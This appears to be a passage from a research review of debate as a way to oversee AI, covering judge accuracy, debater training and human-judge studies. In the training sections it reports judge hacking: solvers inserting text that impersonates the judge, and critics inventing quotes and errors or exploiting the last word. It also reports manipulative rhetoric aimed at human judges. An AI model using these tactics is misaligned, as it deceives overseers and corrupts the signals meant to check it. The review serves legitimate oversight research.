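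The losses were largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, accuracy in debate was about a third. The false answer won at most about two thirds of the time, since the judge could also pick an option that neither model had defended. Jiang and colleagues did not report how often that happened in debates. They also did not test shorter debates, so the harm may have come from the first exchange.

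In a further test with one pair of debaters and judges of three strengths, the collaborative protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by about 3 points with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that strong judges can learn from the conflict, while weak judges find it easier to confirm an agreement.

The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer almost every time, so the judge had little left to decide. The result therefore mainly shows that the stronger models often corrected each other, not that weak judges handle a long collaborative transcript better than a long debate. Even so, a judge that always trusted the better of the two models would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the new protocol. The protocol also depends on both models trying to find the right answer,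 whereas debate is supposed to work even when one of them is trying to mislead the judge.

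## Debaters selected or trained to persuade

Researchers have compared weak debaters with strong ones to test whether a misleading debater fools the judge more often as it gets better at persuasion. These debates usually have the same length, so they don't directly test whether extra rounds help an incorrect debater. A more skilled debater might fool the judge more often without benefiting from extra rounds.

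Researchers can make a debater more persuasive by selecting its best speeches, as in best-of-N sampling, or by training the debating model. Neither method requires knowing which answer is true. If a method helps the false side as much as the true one, the judge's accuracy won't improve.

### Separate ratings for true and false answers

A single Elo rating can't show whether skill favours the truth, because it averages over debates in which the model defended true answers and debates in which it defended false ones. Khan and colleagues therefore also treated each model as two players. One always has the true answer and a rating Eᶜ, and the other always has the false answer and a rating Eᴵ. If debater 1 has the true answer and debater 2 the false one, debater 1's predicted win rate is

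1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

When two copies of one model debate, this is also the judge's predicted accuracy, and it depends only on the gap between the model's two ratings. In the invented example below, a weak model is rated 50 when it argues for the true answer and −50 when it argues for the false one. A strong model is rated 250 and 50.

| Defends the true answer | Defends the false answer | Rating gap | Judge accuracy |
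|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Weak model | 100 | 64% |
| Strong model | Strong model | 200 | 76% |
| Strong model | Weak model | 300 | 85% |
| Weak model | Strong model | 0 | 50% |

The strong model is 100 points better than the weak one at defending false answers. The judge is still more accurate when two strong models debate than when two weak ones do, because the strong model is 200 points better at defending true answers. False arguments can therefore become more persuasive while the judge makes fewer errors. The danger in this example arises when only the incorrect debater is strong.

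### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. They strengthened some with best-of-N sampling and others with critique and refinement, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. They then ran a Swiss-style tournament with four matches per debater, to avoid playing all 190 possible pairings. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions. To measure judge accuracy, they then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

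Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer. Both this advantage and judge accuracy increased with the debaters' overall rating. The underlying model mattered most, and GPT-4-Turbo was rated highest. With best-of-16 sampling, its rating averaged 141 points above plain Claude 2.1's across the judges, which corresponds to a win rate of about 69%. GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling was 60 points below plain Claude 2.1. Sampling 32 speeches instead of 16 did not improve GPT-4-Turbo further.

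As in the experiment on debate length, GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the scoring model. Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. But the link between skill and accuracy was weaker when GPT-4-Base selected the speeches.

The tournament also mixes persuasion with other abilities. A stronger model may find better passages in the story, which helps the true side more than polished prose would. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the relationship between skill and accuracy is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, at the level of GPT-4.

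### Why persuasive consultants did more harm

In consultancy, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that as they increased N, incorrect consultants gained more persuasiveness than correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. Their explanation is that models trained to be honest already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones. Selection therefore has more room to improve arguments for false answers, and it can also find deceptive ways to make them.

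Part of the decline may be arithmetic. If the judge believes a share c of correct consultants and a share i of incorrect ones, its accuracy is ½ (c + 1 − i), as in the earlier formula, and the consultants' average win rate is w = ½ (c + i). Since c can't exceed 100%, a win rate above one half puts a ceiling on accuracy:

judge accuracy ≤ 3/2 − w.

Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, however good the consultants' evidence is. Once the judge believes nearly all the correct consultants, further persuasion can only convince it of more false answers.

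Adding an opponent removes this ceiling. A judge in a debate can't agree with both sides, so a general readiness to agree can raise the incorrect debater's win rate only by lowering the correct debater's. This helps explain why the same sampling method raised accuracy in one protocol and lowered it in the other.

### Weaker links between skill and accuracy

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about *QuALITY* stories. Each debater gave a single speech without seeing its opponent's, because previous models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The model argued both sides of every question, and its reward for each speech increased with how strongly the judge preferred the answer it defended to the alternative.

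Training made the debater more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling added to the gain. Yet judge accuracy was not strongly related to debater ratings. The logic of separate ratings implies that the true and false sides improved by roughly the same amount. The author thought the models' limited abilities at the time were a more likely explanation than a flaw in debate.

Training the judge helped more. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions, averaged over debaters of different strengths, rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% with the same training, so the improvement must have come from reading the speeches better. Accuracy still fell sharply when the incorrect debater was much stronger than the correct one, although the trained judge did better in these mismatches than the untrained one.

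Kenton and colleagues tested the relationship on a wider range of tasks in 2024. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's Gemini, one of them with best-of-4 sampling. They gave only opening speeches, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. Every debater did better when arguing for the true answer. On tasks where the judge could not see the source text, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more skilled, and the judge's accuracy rose. Mathematics, logic and other tasks with nothing hidden from the judge showed no clear trend.

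The best-of-4 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher rating than the plain one, but best-of-4 sampling did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues took this as a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-N sampling is a stand-in for training that takes less compute. They interpreted their finding that three rounds were no better than one in the same way. But they added that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent had just said, which untrained debaters had little reason to do well.

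In another setting, models argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. This matters for training because a model could become more persuasive about its own mistakes. When the chosen answer was wrong, weak judges noticed much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of the correct choices in debate.

### Training with and without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues trained both debaters and consultants, again using the *QuALITY* stories. They started from an extended version of the small Llama 3 8B model and had it imitate debates by people and by GPT-4 models. Then it debated copies of itself over two rounds. At each of its turns, the model in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debates that followed.

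The usual form of this training, called direct preference optimisation, uses only the information that one speech was better than another. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. Their training target for the probability of preferring speech y₀ to speech y₁ was

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% confident after the other, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 61% and 60%, it is only about 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

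The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the training reward never depended on the true answers. Trained consultants also became more persuasive, but judge accuracy in consultancy did not improve. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts, partly because before that training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

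They then compared protocols to find out where debate's advantage came from. The accuracies below are averages over models from different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, but neither has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
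| Debate | Both sides, each having read the other's opening | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from having arguments for both answers. Replying to the opponent added at most 2 points, and some of that could be due to the different training. Judges were also just as accurate after one round of debate as after two, so the chance to refute in the second round gave no visible advantage to either incorrect or correct debaters. This doesn't conflict with the 2024 experiment on debate length, in which the weaker judges' accuracy declined only after round two.

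Training changed how the models used evidence. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Repetition was apparently enough to win because the consultant had no opponent to point it out or offer better evidence.

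Training against an opponent may therefore reduce the correct debater's habit of repeating quotes, one of the problems Khan and colleagues found. But Arnesen and colleagues counted quoted words for both sides together and did not check whether the quotes were decisive. Longer quotes would help the correct debater only if they contained more of the decisive evidence.

The trained debaters also seem to have learned more than how to persuade one judge. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the training judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. A consultant can win by finding phrases that happen to persuade its judge, but in a debate the opponent can find them too.

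### Choosing solutions that survive criticism

In more recent experiments, one model, the solver, chooses its own answer, and a critic then attacks that answer. The main measure is the solver's accuracy, because a developer would ultimately use its solutions without the debate. An experiment can succeed even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as the judge rewards correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

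In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, simulated this contest with best-of-N sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then estimated the chance that each solution was correct, with and without the later speeches. The researchers could select the critiques that lowered this estimate most, and then the solutions that held up best against them. Because they already had all the speeches, they could strengthen the solver or the critic without changing the other.

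When the judge read only solutions, selecting the most convincing ones raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on grid puzzles. On programming tasks, the judge accepted more solutions but fewer of the selected solutions were correct, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the drop in correctness. Selecting more persuasive critiques made no significant further difference.

Rebuttals raised the solver's accuracy on programming tasks and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The solver's win rate also rose more on the Lean tasks than on the others. The rebuttal may have helped wrong proofs survive valid criticism, which would mean that an extra speech made the incorrect side more persuasive. This evidence is weak, since the main experiments covered only 28 questions in total, partly because generating the speeches cost about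 $500 per question.

In one programming task, a persuasive critique correctly rejected a program but for the wrong reason. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gives 6. One critique also got 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A more persuasive critique got 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

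The true average is 5. The first step always reaches one neighbour. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but the number that apparently convinced the judge was also wrong. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it could not work through the calculation in writing. A critic that can persuade such a judge with bad arithmetic could presumably also persuade it that a correct program is wrong.

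Best-of-N sampling can only select from speeches the model already writes. Training over many questions can teach the model tricks it would otherwise almost never try, so the lack of benefit from stronger critics may not carry over to training.

### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters this way in 2026 on competition-style mathematics problems. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both solver and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

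They compared this with training the solver alone on the judge's verdicts. They also trained a solver on the correct answers, to show how well the model could do with perfect rewards.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy was only about 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method overstates its statistical certainty. The more important difference came after the peak, when the solver trained without a critic kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell, whereas the solver trained with one stayed near its peak accuracy.

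The measure of the judge's reliability was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. The coefficient declined steadily when the judge read only solutions, but stayed stable for much longer in debate. The solver without a critic had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

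Debate did not make the critic honest. The critic, whose reward depended on the solver losing, often conceded early in training that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, because they keep only the solver's first speech after training. They think a misleading critique does little harm if it pushes the solver to write better solutions.

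In preliminary experiments with no word limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's biases, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The model's solutions improved as well, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. Here the misleading side did become more persuasive at the end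 of the debate, but this could be because it had the last word, not because the debate was longer.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether knowing the truth is enough to persuade a judge. They rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was correct or not. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task. The judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. This suggests that a debater can know the right answer and still struggle to convince the judge.

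In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. However, a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge believed it.

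### Why a rebuttal helped when extra rounds did not

In the experiment on debate length, weaker judges lost accuracy in long debates. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Unlike the weaker judges in long debates, this judge became more reliable with a critique, and more reliable still with a rebuttal. The solver's accuracy followed the same pattern. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge found no benefit from the rebuttal. The two designs differ in several ways that could affect these results.

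| | Debate length, 2024 | Weakened judge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two answers about a story | Decide whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct |
| What the judge sees | Speeches and quotes, but not the story | The whole problem and solution |
| False answers | One debater always has to defend one | The solver defends one only if it makes a mistake |
| Debaters | Untrained, with best-of-16 sampling | Trained against the judge |
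| Number of speeches | 2 to 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Last word | Neither side, since they write at the same time | The critic without a rebuttal, the solver with one |
| Word limits | 150 per speech | None on the solution, but a limit on later speeches |

The change in who speaks last could explain much of the benefit. Without a rebuttal, the solver could not answer the critic's bluffs, which easily swayed the weakened judge. The third speech let the solver reply, and because the solver was right on most problems, the side with the correct answer usually spoke last. In the experiment on debate length, by contrast, an extra round gave both sides another speech, and neither side spoke last.

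Training makes the protocols even harder to compare, because Kenton and colleagues trained a separate model for each one, so the judge read different solutions and critiques in each. A solver trained to face criticism may write a better first solution, which would raise the solver's accuracy even if the judge learned nothing from the rebuttal. For untrained models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that rebuttals neither improve nor worsen the verdict.

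Rebuttals are probably more useful in mathematics than in story debates because the judge can see more of the disputed material. A solver can point to a line of its solution, and the judge can compare it with the critic's claim. The weakened judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal. A judge in a story debate can't look up the disputed scene, so it may have to choose between two plausible accounts of the same quotes.

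Word limits are less likely to explain the conflict, because both experiments kept the later speeches short. But the 2026 result may not apply to longer speeches. The critic's advantage with unlimited speeches suggests that longer speeches could have harmed the weakened judge, even if an extra short speech helped it.

In the rebuttals, solvers used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, while critics kept inventing quotes. The judge nevertheless became more reliable. An added speech can therefore bring more manipulation into a debate and still reduce the judge's errors, if it lets the correct side answer something false.

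## Experiments with human judges

The fall in accuracy behind the hypothesis occurred with model judges, and people may cope better with long debates. Khan and colleagues found that people picked the true answer in 88% of three-round debates, compared with about 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, but did not vary the number of rounds for people. None of the main experiments with human judges has measured accuracy round by round. The closest is a 2022 experiment in which judges answered at two stages.

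### Short debates that did not help readers

The earliest experiments used short written debates between people, and the results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers one argument for the true answer to a *QuALITY* question about a story and one for a false answer, both written by people who knew the story. The readers also had a short time to look through the story. The arguments did not make them more accurate.

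In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team hired professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, using short extracts from the story as evidence. Sixteen judges answered after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. In a comparison condition, they saw the extracts without the arguments. They could consult the story in both conditions and abstain if unsure.

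| What judges read besides the story | Stage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and arguments | After arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Extracts and arguments | After counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Extracts only | First answer | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Extracts only | Second answer | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |

The counter-arguments had almost no effect on judges' answers. The false answer gained 0.3 percentage points between the two stages, and about as much when judges read no arguments at all. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain, correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments. They rose almost as much when judges saw only extracts, so the additional extracts or reading time probably caused the increase.

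This result is weak evidence against the idea that false arguments become more persuasive to people after the first exchange. But the debates ended with the counter-arguments, so nobody had to defend a claim against criticism. The judges could also check the story, so they may have paid little attention to the debaters.

### Judges who decide when to stop

Michael and colleagues got better results a year later. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers suggest several reasons why their debates helped when earlier ones had not. Their judges could see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, and could ask the debaters questions. The debates also had no fixed end, so a debater tempted to lie always had to consider that there might be another reply. If this last explanation is right, the possibility of another round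 can keep debaters honest even when the judge doesn't ask for one. Nobody has tested this explanation separately from the other differences.

Debates were shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and judges were more accurate in them. But judges chose when to stop, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length. Judges let debates between GPT-4 models run longer than debates between people, 3.8 rounds on average, and were right in 78% of them. By the researchers' measure, the average gain in information per round was close to zero with GPT-4 debaters and 0.09 bits with human ones, though a few confident mistakes can cancel out many small gains.

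Judges had a reason to stop early, since their score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the true answer at the end and t is the number of times they continued the debate. The penalty was small. For a judge whose confidence matches their accuracy, moving from 90% to 92% confidence is enough to make another round worthwhile. Yet 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round discouraged people more than the penalty did. Overconfidence may also have contributed, because judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

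These percentages amount to about eight debates. If another round had corrected the verdicts in all of them, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because some judges would have stayed wrong, and an extra round might have changed some correct early verdicts. Michael and colleagues did not report how many correct verdicts came after one round. They recommend requiring judges to wait at least one more round before deciding, both after the opening speeches and after changing their minds.

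One of their published transcripts shows how further rounds can help the judge. The debate was about why a Russian spy sold small arms to some Cubans. The true answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the false answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening speeches, the judge gave the true answer a probability of 30%, partly because they had overlooked a quote about the weapons. They raised it to 60% after the second round.

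In the third round, the correct debater quoted a passage in which the spy leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this happened after the sale and that the incorrect debater had not disputed it, and raised the probability of the correct answer to 99%. In this debate, the incorrect debater became less persuasive with each round. But the researchers picked this transcript to illustrate a successful debate, so it isn't evidence of what usually happens.

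Long debates looked less favourable in their pilot experiments. At first the judge could not intervene, and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters sometimes repeated the same arguments because they could not tell whether they had already won those points. Other debates ended too soon because the correct debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who did not. Letting the judge comment after each round was meant to solve both problems.

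### Three rounds and no questions

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept the 21 who performed best in a trial phase. They based this choice on how well the participants explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another, without using the correct answers. In the final test, each judge received 47 questions and was not told whether their verdicts were right.

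The judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate, compared with 48% for GPT-4-Turbo, and debate added 28 percentage points in both cases. Some of the human advantage after a debate may therefore come from better guesses beforehand, although people also had less room to improve. Debate reduced errors proportionally more for people, from 40% to 12%, than for GPT-4-Turbo, from 52% to 24%.

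The judges' more confident verdicts were more often correct. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

In another version, the human judge could comment or ask a question after each round. Accuracy was the same as when judges only read a finished debate. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever still seems uncertain. By contrast, Michael and colleagues had the impression that their pilot debates became confusing without a judge's comments, but those debates were between people and had no fixed length.

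### Judges who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story have little reason to prefer either answer, but more recent experiments have used factual claims on which people may already hold mistaken views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The paper also covers climate claims, but only with model judges.

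Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known technologies included 507 people across five conditions. Each person judged a single topic, so what they learned in one debate could not affect their verdict in another. About half began with a false general belief about the technology, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In both studies, judges answered before the first round and after the last.

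| Topic | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 study also reported how often judges changed their minds in each direction, which helps show how persuasive each side was. Among judges with mainstream views, the false side persuaded about 13% of those who had been right to abandon their answer, while the true side won over about 43% of those who had been wrong.

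Consultants, who argued without an opponent, were much more persuasive than debaters. Mainstream judges who had been right gave up the correct answer about 60% of the time when an incorrect consultant disagreed with them. Correct consultants persuaded 78% of the mainstream judges who had been wrong. Adding an opponent therefore made both sides less persuasive, but it weakened the incorrect side more. Sceptical judges improved by 7 points with debate, about as much as mainstream judges, but they also improved by 5 points with consultancy. The difference between their results after debate and after consultancy was not statistically significant.

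The gain of 16 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment looks larger, but it is harder to interpret. The judges began below the 50% they would have reached by guessing, presumably because false beliefs led some of them to the wrong answer. A debate that only made them doubt those beliefs would also have moved them towards 50%. Their final score of 57.6% comes from about 90 people, too few to distinguish it clearly from chance. Another group of judges in the same study rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, which doubt alone would not explain, but that rise was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

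The second group then discussed the debate among themselves for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62%. This discussion differed from a longer debate because the judges heard no new arguments from the debaters. Combining judges' separate verdicts worked better than discussion. In a reanalysis of the data, accuracy with confidence-weighted votes rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

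Neither study can show whether the improvement came in the first round or the last. People's accuracy might have peaked after one round and then fallen, but still ended higher than it began.

### Rhetoric that shifts verdicts

A debater can also gain votes without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches, which described the case, made the accusation and rebutted the opponent. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment. The 369 participants each read one debate and then said who they thought the culprit was.

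The rhetoric raised the win rate of whichever side used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of manipulation. Each seemed to help the side that used it, but the effect was statistically significant only for all four combined.

Liu and colleagues had screened the debates with six model judges, keeping a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the other. Unscreened debates might have had less effect on people. But training a model against human judges would in effect select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way, because the model would repeat whatever had won in the past.

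The finding fits the hypothesis only if incorrect debaters use such rhetoric more than correct ones. Incorrect debaters may have more reason to use it, because their evidence is weaker. But Liu and colleagues told the models when to use it, so the experiment doesn't show which side would choose to. The experiment also never let both sides use it in the same debate, where the effects might have cancelled out. An extra round would give each side another opportunity to use it, but the experiment did not vary the number of speeches.

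The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulating side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, while those who focused on other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. Pointing judges to the physical evidence might therefore help, although people who reason well may simply be more likely to mention it.

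Human judges were also right more often when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Model judges in an earlier experiment had instead favoured the second speaker. However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, with the true side first in two and second in the other two. The human result is therefore weak evidence of a first-speaker advantage, since the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

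### Are true claims more persuasive in conversation?

The case for debate assumes that the truth is easier to argue for. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption in conversations with a single advisor. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in a fourth.

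A participant who had caught the advisor making mistakes might distrust it later, even when it was right. The researchers therefore pooled only conversations in which the participant could not tell from the advisor's record whether it was now telling the truth. In the 677 cases where a model disagreed with the participant, it won them over 81% of the time when its claim was true and 71% when it was false.

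This advantage depended almost entirely on how confident participants were in their original answer. For people who were 50% sure, true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. A judge in a story debate usually starts without a confident answer, so if the result carries over to debate, true claims would have little advantage until the judge had learned something.

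The advantage of true claims also depended on conversation. When the model only stated which answer was correct, without reasons, false claims were at least as persuasive as true ones. Explanations, or the chance to question them, seem to help people notice false claims. This supports some exchange of arguments, but not necessarily a long one. Jones and colleagues found that the number of messages was barely related to the advisor's success. In one experiment, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive, but participants could end a conversation early, so those who were quickly convinced may have had shorter ones.

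Feedback strongly affected how much people trusted the advisor. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them on the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that had been right four times. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, which may have helped them learn how incorrect debaters behave. But Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy in the final test without such feedback, so it isn't essential when an opponent can point out mistakes.

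In the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 was more persuasive overall, succeeding 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of true claims may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

The gap between success rates for true and false claims was smaller for models than for human advisors, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive at best. People may also have trouble arguing for something they think is false. When human advisors had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned claim was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. The models may have had a smaller gap because they were better at defending claims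 they would not otherwise have made, rather than more persuasive in general.

Models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false claim, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations about true claims. When Jones and colleagues removed these cases, the overall advantage of true claims fell just short of statistical significance, though it still depended on the participant's confidence. As in the story debates, if models defend false claims reluctantly or badly, the truth can look more persuasive than it would against a determined opponent.

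Adding an opponent could change the outcome when persuaders are stronger. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with model judges, the judges were more accurate in debate when the models arguing were more persuasive, but less accurate in consultancy. Jones and colleagues propose running debates of this kind on factual questions like the ones they used. These could show whether an opponent helps people who were unsure of their answer at the start, for whom the truth had almost no advantage.

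## Groups of models that argue toward agreement

In debates without an outside judge, several models, often three to seven, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may change its own answer. After one or more rounds of this, the group adopts the majority's answer.

Results from these groups can seem to support the hypothesis that incorrect debaters become more persuasive as a debate goes on. Accuracy sometimes falls in later rounds, and models give up correct answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models gave up correct answers after a partner objected with invalid arguments. If discussion can lead a model away from a correct answer, it might do the same to a judge.

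But this evidence is indirect. No model in the group has to defend a false answer, and a model that is wrong can correct itself. Each model also sees how many others hold each answer, unlike a judge who hears one debater per side. A model may switch answers because it is outnumbered, or simply because it was asked the question again.

### Agreement after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tried to separate these causes. Seven models from seven companies judged whether each of 600 programs was correct. They first gave their verdicts separately. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each. The table covers the 291 programs for which every answer was readable in every round.

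| Round | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Individual verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy barely moved, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

This rapid agreement looks like persuasion, so Shu checked by repeating the first round with parts of the discussion removed. On the 280 programs with readable answers in every version, 43.2% of the verdicts were unanimous before that round.

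| What each model received before answering again | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| A request to take a second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Having the models take a second look without any peers produced 79.6% of the rise, so most of it did not require persuasion. Some models in the full discussion may still have switched because of an argument, even if they would have switched anyway. Adding the reasoning to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points, and the longer prompt may have caused part of that increase.

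In the full discussion, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority of the other models. Shu interprets this mainly as dissenters giving way to the majority. But the models also converged when they could not see one another's verdicts, so many of these changes would probably have gone the same way without that information.

The random verdicts should be a better test of conformity, and 89.5% of the changes matched the random majority. However, each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority of the six shown to a model would be "correct" in almost 99% of cases without a tie. A model that became more lenient on a second look, and so switched to "correct" more often, would have appeared to follow the majority.

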